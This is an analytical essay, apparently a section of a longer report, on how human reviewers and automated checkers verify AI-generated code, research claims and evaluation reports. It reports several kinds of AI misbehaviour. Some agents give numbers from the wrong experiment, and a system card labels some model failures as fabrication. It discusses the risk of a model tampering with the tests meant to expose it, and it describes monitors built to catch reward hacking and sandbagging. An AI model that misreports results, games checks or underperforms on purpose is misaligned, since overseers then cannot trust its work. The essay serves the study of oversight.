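Some people check a lot even when they don't have to check any particular claim. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article about the film industry, the data behind it and a browser extension for testing the article's claims. Of the extension's four tools, one gave an automatic verdict, one was a chatbot, and two let people search the data and draw charts themselves.

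Participants chose which claims to investigate and how. They investigated 156 claims, about seven each, and gave verdicts on 133. On average they used 3.7 of the four tools. In 55 instances, someone built a chart after the automatic check had already returned a verdict. This is good evidence that people don't always accept an automated answer when they can.

The conditions in this study differed from those of a reviewer deciding whether to open a transcript. The researchers had asked the participants to fact-check, set aside half an hour for it and watched them over a video call. The data and tools were beside the article, so each check took little effort. Most participants were used to working with data and charts. The researchers had told participants that the study was about their process, not whether their answers were right, so fear of a mistake probably doesn't explain why they checked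 so much. The instruction, the time set aside and the easy tools are more plausible reasons, though the study doesn't show how much each one mattered.

The effort required still affected what people did. Fifteen of the 22 participants let the AI pick out claims before looking for any themselves, and one admitted to being too lazy to select them one by one. Another avoided the chart tool because it took too much mental effort. Two investigated only claims the AI had found.

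The researchers had planted six claims in the article: three true, two misleading and one that the data could not settle. They could compare participants with the automatic check on 79 verdicts about these claims. Participants were right on 76% of them and the automatic check on 71%. On the misleading claims, participants were right 15 times out of 29 and the automatic check 12 times.

Most of the mistakes concerned a single claim, that audiences universally prefer serious stories. It was based on a true statistic, that dramas have the highest average rating, so checking the number would only make the claim look more credible. Evaluation reports can also draw unsupported conclusions from accurate numbers, as with the claim that generality reduces accuracy.

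The same figures put coverage at roughly 60%, since 22 people and six planted claims could have produced 132 verdicts and the comparison includes 79. The true coverage may be somewhat higher, because the comparison leaves out any claim for which the automatic check had no verdict. The true and misleading claims had about 15 verdicts each, while the one claim that the data could not settle had five. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues don't explain the difference, and one claim is too few to establish a pattern. But if reviewers tend to choose claims that they can settle with the data in front of them, optional review will cover questions of judgement least, although the case for a human reviewer is strongest there.

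## Why checking effort falls with workload and deadlines

A reviewer who has to check every claim may still check less carefully over time because of a growing workload, a run of clean results, errors so rare that she stops noticing them, or a deadline. She may skip some claims, which lowers coverage, and miss more errors in the claims she does check, which lowers the detection rate. The lower detection rate is harder to see because a hurried check and a careful one can leave the same record.

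Most of the recent evidence comes from software development, where programmers propose changes to shared code as pull requests. Colleagues can comment on a pull request, ask for changes or approve it before someone merges it into the main version. The hosting site records the date of each step. AI agents now write many pull requests, and reviewers' workloads have risen quickly enough for researchers to see how people respond.

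### More work than people can read

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of outputs that an organisation can check:

checked share = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (κ*G*)

Here *m* is the share of checking that a program can do, *V* is the reviewers' total capacity, κ (kappa) is the capacity one output takes up, and *G* is the number of outputs. If reviewers have spare capacity, the share checked is 100%.

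Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 outputs. A program checks 20% of them, or 200, and people have time to check 400 of the remaining 800, so 60% are checked. If output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the program checks 400 of the 2,000 outputs, but people can still check only 400 of the remaining 1,600, and the checked share falls to 40%. To get back to 60%, the organisation would have to double its reviewers' capacity or find a program that can check 40% of the outputs.

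Gan's formula leaves out the error rate of the unchecked outputs and how reviewers choose what to read. It also treats κ as fixed, although a reviewer with twice as much to read can spend half as long on each item. Recorded coverage would then stay at 60% while the detection rate fell.

Reviewing capacity can keep pace with submissions if organisers require people to review. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, yet Gan finds that each paper has had about four reviews since 2021. One reason is that from 2025 ICLR required every submission to have an author who had registered to review. It is hard to tell whether the reviews became shallower. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, but it was only 404 in 2019. Reviewers' confidence in their assessments fell from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, and most of that drop had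 happened by 2023.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm where review capacity did not keep up. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

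| | Before the surge | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

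The capacity formula fits the commented reviews surprisingly well. If each reviewer comments on a fixed number of pull requests, 1.5 times the reviewers and 3.1 times the work should reduce the share of pull requests that received comments from 39% to about 19%. He and colleagues report 21%. They also found that the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while the same reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly stable capacity for careful review, and handled the extra work by approving more of it without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing to comment on.

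The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier one fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if reviewers had let through many more faults. After merging an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects.

This seriously challenges the assumption that less human review must do damage. But automated review expanded at the same time, so it may have caught errors in what people no longer read. Some software faults also become obvious because they cause crashes or annoy customers. A wrong figure in an evaluation report may cause no such visible problem, as HAL's doubled costs showed. An evaluation team could therefore keep issuing few corrections however many errors it missed.

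Open-source AI projects show a similar difference between how many changes people review and how closely they review them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares code repositories from 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024 and in the three quarters ending in June 2026. Among pull requests with no detected use of AI, the share with at least one human review held at about 80%. But the number of human comments on specific lines, per thousand lines changed, fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate, and to 36% of it for pull requests with detected AI use. Wordier code may explain part of the drop, because it lowers the number of comments per line.

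In early 2024, people reviewed about half of the pull requests from accounts that use automation to submit them in bulk. That share later fell below 30% overall, and to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout the period.

Other studies find that AI-written code gets more attention than human code, at least when somebody reviews it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues on 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. These results don't rule out a general decline in checking effort, because they compare two kinds of code rather than the same reviewers under light and heavy loads.

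Comments on a pull request are also an unreliable sign that someone has checked it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their data received no review. When people did get involved, they were often instructing an agent, which adds comments but no independent assessment.

### What reviewers hand over

A small case study comes closer than any of these counts to showing which parts of the work people stop reading. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined 786 pull requests merged over twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software. Of these, 657 had signs of agent involvement. Adam Manji is the company's technical lead and directed many of the coding agents whose work the company had to review.

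Merges rose from 45.4 to 128.8 a week after the team began requiring approval from someone other than the author. Manji treats these figures as context only. The company changed its automatic tests and its merging procedure in the same weeks, and the team cleared a backlog of 174 merges in one week.

Two engineers gave most of the approvals. One told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff is the list of changed lines). This engineer leaves several jobs to review agents and automatic tests:

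- reading the code line by line
- running the tests
- confirming that a change is still the same as when someone last approved it
- checking that the author applied earlier suggestions

One engineer checks the agents' findings, chooses the final wording of the review and decides whether to block the change. The other engineer reported reading more of the code, especially the tests that agents write.

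The first engineer described spending less effort on reading and more on making decisions. This illustrates how review can change but doesn't establish that volume caused the change, because there were only two respondents and both reported to the manager who wrote the questions. Reviewers also requested changes more often under the new rule, on 5.2% of pull requests compared with 2.7% before it.

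Both engineers said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. In one case an automatic test had passed, but it failed three of the five times the engineer ran it. Someone who checks only an agent's findings can easily miss what the agent missed. If evaluators also hand over reading to agents, they should at least still check some results against the source, such as by comparing a sample of grades with the transcripts.

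In the last two weeks, all 263 merges into the company's main version (excluding those from an automatic updating tool) had an approval from an account other than the author's. The approval record therefore suggested 100% human coverage. But for 71 of the merges, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to an agent, but nobody recorded which, so nobody can say whether a person looked at those 71 changes.

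### A run of clean results

A reviewer who keeps finding no errors has reason to expect fewer of them, and so to check less if she weighs the cost of a check against its likely benefit. Suppose she starts by assuming that one claim in ten is false, but is only as confident in this as if she had seen ten claims and found one error. After *n* more claims that all look sound, her estimate is 1/(10 + *n*). After six, it is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, which was the break-even point in the earlier example of a reviewer who pays $100 for a check. After a seventh, her estimate falls below that point and she stops checking.

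Her reasoning is sensible, but seven clean-looking claims are weak evidence. If 10% of claims are still false and she catches 80% of the false ones she reads, the chance that seven in a row look clean is 0.92<sup>7</sup>, or 56%. If she reads quickly and catches only 30%, the chance is 81%. So more often than not she would stop checking even though the claims had not changed, and she would then no longer collect the evidence that could correct her.

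Habituation is a less deliberate process, in which people respond less to a stimulus because they have met it many times. The most direct study of it in AI code review is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). From a public dataset of pull requests by AI agents, Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten, and who together had written 11,429 reviews over about seven months. They put each person's reviews in order, divided the pooled reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time, and compared the groups.

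| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing the first and last tenths makes the change look as large as possible. When the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

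Yu and colleagues think this pattern best fits habituation under a growing workload. Alternatively, the agents' code may have improved, so that reviewers were right to approve more of it. All the agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

Reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments (a correlation of −0.56). This is Yu and colleagues' main argument against the rival explanation that reviewers were merely trusting better code. If that were so, they reason, reviewers would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. But the number of comments doesn't measure how closely someone inspects code, because a reviewer who reads good code closely finds less to comment on. Better code would therefore produce the same correlation.

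Change requests halved, but this is equally ambiguous. The code may have had half as many faults, or reviewers may have noticed half as many.

The longer wait doesn't show whether reviewers spent less time reading, either. It is counted from the opening of the pull request, so it includes time in the queue, and nobody measured reading time itself. The researchers infer that active reading time fell, but their data would also fit reviewers who were busier and got to each request later.

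Two other checks provide stronger evidence. In the same repositories, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. This rules out reviewers becoming more lenient about everything, but not better AI code, which would also raise approval for agents alone. The researchers also tried to separate the effect of each reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. Approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date, which should have mattered if the agents were improving for everyone. However, experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate their effects.

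Another possible explanation is that people who work with an agent for months learn to give it better instructions and more suitable tasks. Duma and colleagues used the same dataset and found that people often steered the agents whose work they reviewed. A reviewer with months of experience could receive better code than a newcomer on the same day.

Yu and colleagues have good evidence that people approved more and commented less as they gained experience with AI code, but not that more faults got through. Fresh reviewers could check this by assessing early and late approvals without knowing which were which.

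When reported errors fall, a team that relies on human certification can't tell from the rate alone whether the work has improved or the reviewers are checking less carefully. If 10% of claims are false and the detection rate drops from 80% to 40%, reported errors fall from 8% of checked claims to 4%. A manager might mistake this for progress and cut review time further.

### Errors that are rare

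People also miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, even if they know it will appear sometimes. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, much as an airport screener examines bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

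People who rarely find anything appear to give up each search sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report a find. More time would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

Later experiments showed that some of the misses were slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back a response, and the effect largely disappeared. Their volunteers had apparently got into the habit of pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with more realistic luggage images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

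Experts doing their own jobs also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

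The mammogram study is the better guide to evaluation, because the readers were trained and the errors mattered. But reading a transcript differs from scanning an image, since a reviewer can follow an argument and recompute a number. The greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues also gives some reason for caution, since early errors hardly changed how people judged later figures. However, participants were exposed to errors only briefly, and no study has yet measured how the rarity of errors affects people who check evaluation claims.

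If the effect carries over, it would distort the random checks that measure how often a program is wrong. In the earlier example of dividing the work, errors were much rarer among the claims the program accepted than among those it flagged. A reviewer who catches 80% of false claims among the flagged ones might catch only 60% among the accepted ones. In her random sample of 195, she would then find about five errors instead of seven. If she corrected for missed errors by assuming she caught 80%, she would estimate the program's error rate at 3.4% instead of the true 4.5%. Better automated checkers would make errors among accepted claims even rarer, which could increase the bias.

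### When the time runs out

The best evidence on time limits comes from the US patent office. Examiners have about 19 hours on average to decide whether an application deserves a patent, and certain promotions cut that time by roughly 10% to 15%. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows examiners through these promotions. With less time, the same examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

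Each examiner is compared with herself, so differences between strict and lenient examiners can't explain the result. The extra patents were also weaker, which we would not expect if promoted examiners were just using their greater experience to recognise good applications quickly.

Which error a reviewer makes when she runs out of time depends on the default decision. A patent examiner grants a patent unless she finds a reason to refuse it, such as an earlier invention that is too similar. A reviewer who certifies every claim in which she sees no fault follows the same default, so a shortage of time would let more faults through. HLE-Verified reversed the default by requiring positive evidence that a question was sound. Under that rule, a shortage of time would leave more questions uncertified.

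A rushed check does less harm if another one follows. In *Procrastination in the Workplace* (2016), Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners completed nearly half of their first reports just before the deadline. The main harm was delay, because later rounds of examination dealt with the rushed reports' weaknesses. If a company releases a model as soon as someone signs the safety conclusion, there is no later round to correct a rushed check before release.

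Pressure can also lead a team to suspend a check. Manji describes a few days when Bashi AI was urgently fixing security problems. Under a recorded emergency change, the agents' scripts switched off the approval rule before a merge and restored it immediately afterwards. From 28 September to 2 October, 18 of 59 merges lacked the required evidence. Colleagues approved 14 of these after the merge and never approved the other four.

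With the rule switched off, the merging script was the only check left, and it misread the test results. It recorded four changes as passing when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before the merge. The emergency explains why the human check failed that day, but not why the automated one did. The team turned the rule back on after the emergency and kept it on, so a lapse under pressure doesn't have to become permanent.

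### Time pressure at an AI developer

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting how they tested it and what they concluded. In a short section on evaluation integrity in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that its staff, under time pressure, used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. It adds that as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

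This statement is unusually direct, but Anthropic doesn't say how many changes the model made or how many of them a person read. The sentence about accepting changes is a warning about what could happen, and Anthropic does not report that it happened with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic worries that a model with harmful goals could tamper with the tests meant to expose it. It considers the risk small for Opus 4.6, because it doesn't expect its current training methods to produce a model with dangerous goals and found no evidence of such goals. The second reason is partly circular, since Anthropic looked for that evidence using an evaluation process that the model had helped to maintain.

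Neither reason covers mistakes made without bad intentions. The code that doubled HAL's costs would have done the same damage no matter who wrote it. A model pushed to fix a broken test could introduce a similar fault, and a tired engineer could accept it because the output looked plausible.

The same card shows how the human share of the work can grow just when time is short. Benchmark tasks could rule out dangerous abilities in AI research only for models below certain limits, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher, though some believed it might already come close with sufficiently powerful tools. In Gan's formula, *m* falls as models outgrow the automated tests, because people have to judge more of the evidence.

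Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but did not name any. Time pressure came up again with the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, and published the review. According to a blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, the review described the assessment as "assembled under real time pressure". According to AllThings.How, a technology site, Anthropic broadly agreed with the review, which also noted open questions and a thinner record of internal use than for some earlier releases.

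The model's remark alone would be weak evidence, because a model has no independent information about how busy the staff were. Anthropic's agreement gives it more weight. An AI review of the draft could catch gaps or inconsistencies. But it doesn't give people more time, and a reviewer who sees only the written assessment can't tell that a scorer produced the wrong numbers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, again includes a review by Claude. Its table of contents lists no section on time pressure. In its account of how Anthropic assesses risk, experts document their findings, colleagues give feedback and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination, but the account gives no minimum time for any of them to examine the evidence.

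The Opus 4.8 card also gives a reason to read a model's repairs carefully. Anthropic presents five examples in which the model fell short of human researchers, and labels two as fabrication and two as skipping an easy check. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported, so engineers may be right to trust it more. But they would need to know how often it still fails before deciding how much of its work on the tests they can leave unread.

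## How people and automated checkers compare on the same claims

How much a team loses by having people review fewer claims depends on how accurate those people are and how accurate a program would be on the same claims. Researchers rarely measure both. Most studies treat human labels as correct and count every disagreement as the program's error.

Suppose a person judges 90% of claims correctly, a program judges 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 86% of the claims (0.90 × 0.95 where both are right, plus 0.10 × 0.05 where both are wrong). If the person's labels are used as the answer key, the program scores 86% and the person 100%, although the program is more accurate. A program that copied all the person's mistakes would also score 100%.

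A fair comparison of people and automated checkers needs correct answers that came from neither. Researchers can plant errors so that they know in advance which claims are false, but this helps only if the planted errors resemble real ones. They can also pool the verdicts of people and programs and have someone judge each one without knowing its source, but this won't reveal errors that everyone missed. They can check some claims against existing records. For example, anyone with HAL's files can recalculate what a run cost.

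Nguyen-Truong and colleagues planted claims in their film article, and people did about as well on them as the automatic check. But the check was one of the tools those people used, so the two scores aren't independent.

### Tracing a number to its experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on numbers in research papers written by AI agents. The papers came from the Into the Unknown benchmark, in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The benchmark's makers published the files the agents left behind, so anyone can look for the experiment behind a number.

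The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes, which left 211 real claims:

| Label | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Traceable: the files give this value for the result described | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value belongs to another run, metric or experiment | 47 |
| Not found: no file supports the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but measured something other than what the paper claimed. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated this share at 81%. Some papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as an average over several. One paper reported 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. The other six numbers weren't in the files, but they may not have been invented, since an agent can compute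 a value without saving it.

This defeats the obvious automated check of searching the files for the number. That search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a deterministic checker that also compares the words around the number. One of the papers stated that a quantity called the half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The checker handled this claim as follows:

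1. It collected the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, along with the words that label each one. It ignored the agent's prose and code, because a number written there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
2. It looked for values that round to 0.8749 and found two.
3. It scored how well each label matched the wording in the paper. The better match was 0.87487, under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38. The minimum for certification is 0.12.
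4. It repeated the search for ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the real one, from 0.8739 to 0.8759. None scored as high as the real value, so it certified the claim.

The score in the third step is:

shared words / (√(distinct words in either text) × √(words in the paper's context))

The first square root lowers the score of long, general labels that overlap a little with everything. The decoys guard against coincidental matches. If a file holds hundreds of similar results under similar labels, almost any number will have a plausible match, but some decoys will match just as well, so the checker will not certify the match.

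Another paper reported 0.1000 as an encoder's result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, so a plain search would have accepted it. The best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker withheld its certificate. The human label was also "wrong source".

### How far the certificates hold

The checker certified 85 of the 211 claims, and human reviewers labelled 78 of those as traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval: 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the checker's thresholds before anyone labelled a claim, so they could not have tuned them to the answers. They deliberately sampled extra certified claims, which would make up about 23% of the full set of numbers from these papers.

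A missing certificate is a poor reason to reject a number. Of the 126 claims that the checker did not certify, 80 were traceable, so a team that treated every uncertified number as wrong would be right about only 46 of them (37%). The checker often failed to certify a traceable number because other numbers in the sentence weakened the match, or because an unrelated log line scored higher.

The researchers also tested the checker by planting one more wrong value for each of 1,351 claims. It certified 1.3% of these values, and would have certified 18.9% without the ten decoys. But the decoys made no difference to precision against the human labels, because the agents had mostly misplaced real numbers rather than invented them, and the comparison of words is meant to catch misplaced numbers. A team that tested its checkers only with made-up numbers would learn little about the errors these agents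 made.

Two of the paper's authors labelled the claims, and their consistency gives some idea of how reliable people are at this task. On the 48 claims that both labelled, they agreed 47 times on whether the number was traceable. But that was after the first annotator had revised four labels that a consistency review with an AI assistant had found to break the written rules. The second annotator had independently chosen the revised label in all four cases, so the revisions were probably right. The first annotator also relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, and reached the same verdict on traceability in 17. Every change was towards "wrong source", so some of the 78 confirmed certificates may be too generous.

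The human and automated checks were also linked in a less visible way. For each claim, the annotators saw the three best matches from an automatic search. They could open other files, but if the true source ranked fourth, both the annotator and the program could easily have missed it.

### A model judge on the same numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same evidence and labelling guide to a model judge, Claude Opus 5.5. The judge accepted about 95% of the traceable numbers in this sample, while the checker certified 49%. The judge also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them real values from the wrong source, while the checker certified 7. The sample includes extra claims that the checker had certified, so the gap in unsupported numbers accepted would probably be larger in a typical paper.

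The two methods make different mistakes. For 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, their published counts imply the following:

| Verdicts | Claims | Traceable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both accepted the number | 52 | 51 |
| Only the model judge accepted it | 50 | 40 |
| Only the checker accepted it | 5 | 0 |
| Neither accepted it | 22 | 3 |

The judge rejected five of the checker's six wrong certificates and none of its right ones. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason to certify a claim only when both accept it. A person would then have 77 of the 129 claims left to read, and one false claim would be certified. The 50 claims that only the judge accepted are most worth the reviewer's time, since four in five are sound and the rest are unsound even though a capable model accepted them.

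Automated judges also reach different verdicts on whole papers. On research integrity, the benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 submissions. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again with the same instructions and rubric. GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the 30, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

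Each judge graded very consistently when it saw a submission more than once, so a rerun would not have revealed the problem. Nobody ruled on the disputed points, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate. The second judge was most lenient towards models from its own developer, Anthropic, but with 30 submissions this could be chance. The software around the two judges also differed, so the model may not be the only cause of their different grades.

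A judge can assess the claims it examines well and still miss most of a report. Claude Opus 5.5, this time as an author, earned a slightly higher integrity score than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified 14% of Opus's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The official judge applied only about 2.4 traceability criteria per submission, so it looked at just a few headline numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus's headline numbers were right while many of its other numbers were hard to trace. They read 14 of the uncertified numbers, found that some were traceable after all and some appeared in no file, and left their explanation as a hypothesis.

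### Finding claims and finding faults

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares human peer reviewers with an automated checker by pooling the work of both. The checker lists the claims in a research paper and tests each one against the literature, the derivations and, where it can, the results of running the paper's code. It labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

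Ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience did the same job as FactReview on 36 papers, with three students per paper. They listed the claims and gave each a status before seeing any system's output. The researchers then merged the human and automated lists and removed duplicates, and adjudicators who could not see where each claim came from removed the invalid ones. The average student found 68.3% of the remaining claims, and FactReview found 88.1%.

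This design can show the program outperforming the human, which makes the result much more informative than a score against human labels. It tests only the fairly modest skill of listing claims, though, and a checker can list a claim and then misjudge it. Both figures are also too high by an unknown amount, since the pool leaves out any claim that both the human and the program missed. The 68.3% is for one student working alone. If three students missed claims independently, together they would find 97% (1 − 0.317³). People tend to overlook the same things, so the real figure would be lower, but three readers might still match the program.

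The students and FactReview agreed on the status of only 61.5% of the claims that both had listed. Much of the difference may come from the students being more cautious. They marked 53.6% of their claims as unverified, and FactReview reached a verdict on more than two-thirds of those. Yue and colleagues don't report how often each side was right when they disagreed.

In a comparison of reported faults, FactReview found 77.2% of the confirmed problems that students had reported in their reviews. It also reported problems the students had not mentioned, and other participants accepted 84.6% of those after checking the evidence. Evidently, each side finds real faults that the other misses. The 84.6% figure is less reliable because each problem came with an argument for it, and people can anchor on a machine's suggestion.

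In a further test, reviewers working alone reported 5.6 known faults per paper in 95.6 minutes. When they also had FactReview's report, they reported 9.4 in 24.8 minutes, and with a report from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they reported 7.1 in 33.7 minutes. The list of known faults favours FactReview somewhat, because annotators built it by correcting a list of claims that FactReview had extracted, though they also added claims it had missed.

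The list was also much longer than any review. The paper's totals imply that the 60 papers with complete lists had at least 22 faults each on average. Reviewers don't try to report every fault, so the share they mentioned isn't a fair detection rate for either condition. Still, the totals suggest that a review with six good criticisms can leave most of a paper's faulty claims unmentioned.

Neither people nor automated checkers could settle some claims, because checking them required a working experiment. The system completed at least one experiment for 14 of the 28 papers with code, and obtained usable evidence for 8. In one success, it tested a program that was supposed to draw city scenes from a written description. The system asked for a "university campus" and then an "industrial district", and found that the program passed identical descriptions to its renderer. A single model call that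 read the paper without running anything had labelled the claim "supported".

Yue and colleagues also separated gathering evidence from reaching a verdict. A program that applied their fixed rules to the evidence labelled 6.8% of the faulty claims as supported, compared with 12.4% for a language model that applied the same rules to the same evidence. If a team can write down the rules for a judgement, a program is therefore probably better at applying them, even if a model has to gather the evidence and assess each piece.

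### When the standard decides the result

In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) checked how well machine-learning papers supported 800 statements from their peer reviews, such as a complaint that an experiment was missing. Two models proposed a label for each statement, and a person decided when the labels differed. On 300 statements that two annotators had also labelled by hand, the resulting labels matched the human consensus 90.3% of the time.

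The 90.3% is the accuracy of models and a person working together, since about 40% of the statements needed the human tie-breaker. The labels also came from discussions in which the papers' authors had replied to the reviewers. A model given only the paper matched the hand labels at most 38% of the time. Always answering "partially supported", the most common label, would have scored 36%.

The same two models, again with a human tie-breaker, also labelled all 800 statements using only the papers. The two sets of labels agreed on 175 statements (22%), and the number marked "not determined" rose from 84 to 359. Since the models were the same both times, most of the disagreement must come from differences in the evidence and the question. Authors know things about their work that they left out of the paper, but they also have a reason to dispute criticism, so neither set is obviously correct.

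Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues knew that the papers supported one set of 500 claims, because they had extracted the claims from those papers. The best model accepted 90% of them. The researchers read 150 of the models' errors and found that in 83 the model had the right passage but rejected the claim over a small detail, such as an exact count. In another 54, the search had not retrieved the passage. Because the set contains no false claims, it can show only how often a model wrongly rejects a supported claim, and a program that accepted everything would score 100%.

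The choice of standard mattered even more in a study of medical notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined three commercial products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's notes. Models searched 565 notes and proposed 5,898 possible errors important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained.

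Clinicians who reviewed a sample without seeing the panel's verdicts judged 45 of 46 candidate errors to be genuine. Among the errors that had survived the panel's review, a physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The clinicians also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in, so their review doesn't show that the panel could tell genuine errors from false ones.

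The panel's refusals don't necessarily conflict with this, because its instructions allowed it to dismiss a real discrepancy as trivial or as normal practice in note-taking. The panel had also rated the refused items as important. Still, Fox and colleagues admit they can't tell whether nearly all the candidates were real or whether clinicians asked to check flags tend to accept them. Planting a few plainly false candidates would have helped to settle this.

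The count also depended on the instructions. When a lenient instruction replaced the strict one for 1,295 of the candidates, with the same model, evidence and settings, the share that the model verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The choice of model also affected the results. Under the strict instruction, one model found at least one error in 27.8% of the sampled notes and the other in 54.8%. An evaluation team that reports an error rate from a model judge without publishing the judge's instructions leaves out one of the main things that determined the rate.

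### Errors in what a text leaves out

The medical notes also show why some errors are harder to settle than others. Two of the products sometimes recorded a physical examination after a telephone call, a claim that a person or a model with the transcript can refute. When a note leaves something out, the checker has to decide whether it belonged there, and competent clinicians may disagree about that.

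Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this study, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. This difference is weak evidence that models overlook omissions, the problem named in the title of the researchers' companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The earlier audits used different standards, and this study could count the same error more than once. In the one earlier study that counted notes instead of errors, physicians reported an omission in 18% of notes, close to the 15.4% that the panel found.

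Automated checkers can also miss what an evaluation report leaves out. A program can easily check a reported score, but the report may not say how many runs failed or never finished. Masters and colleagues found this omission in all 50 repositories they audited. A checker will miss it unless someone has set it up to look. That test is easy to automate, so the harder part is knowing what a complete report should contain.

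### Cheating and underperformance in transcripts

METR built a dataset called MALT to test models that monitor agents' transcripts. It has 10,919 runs on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The monitors check in particular for reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by bypassing the rules of the task, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does worse than it could.

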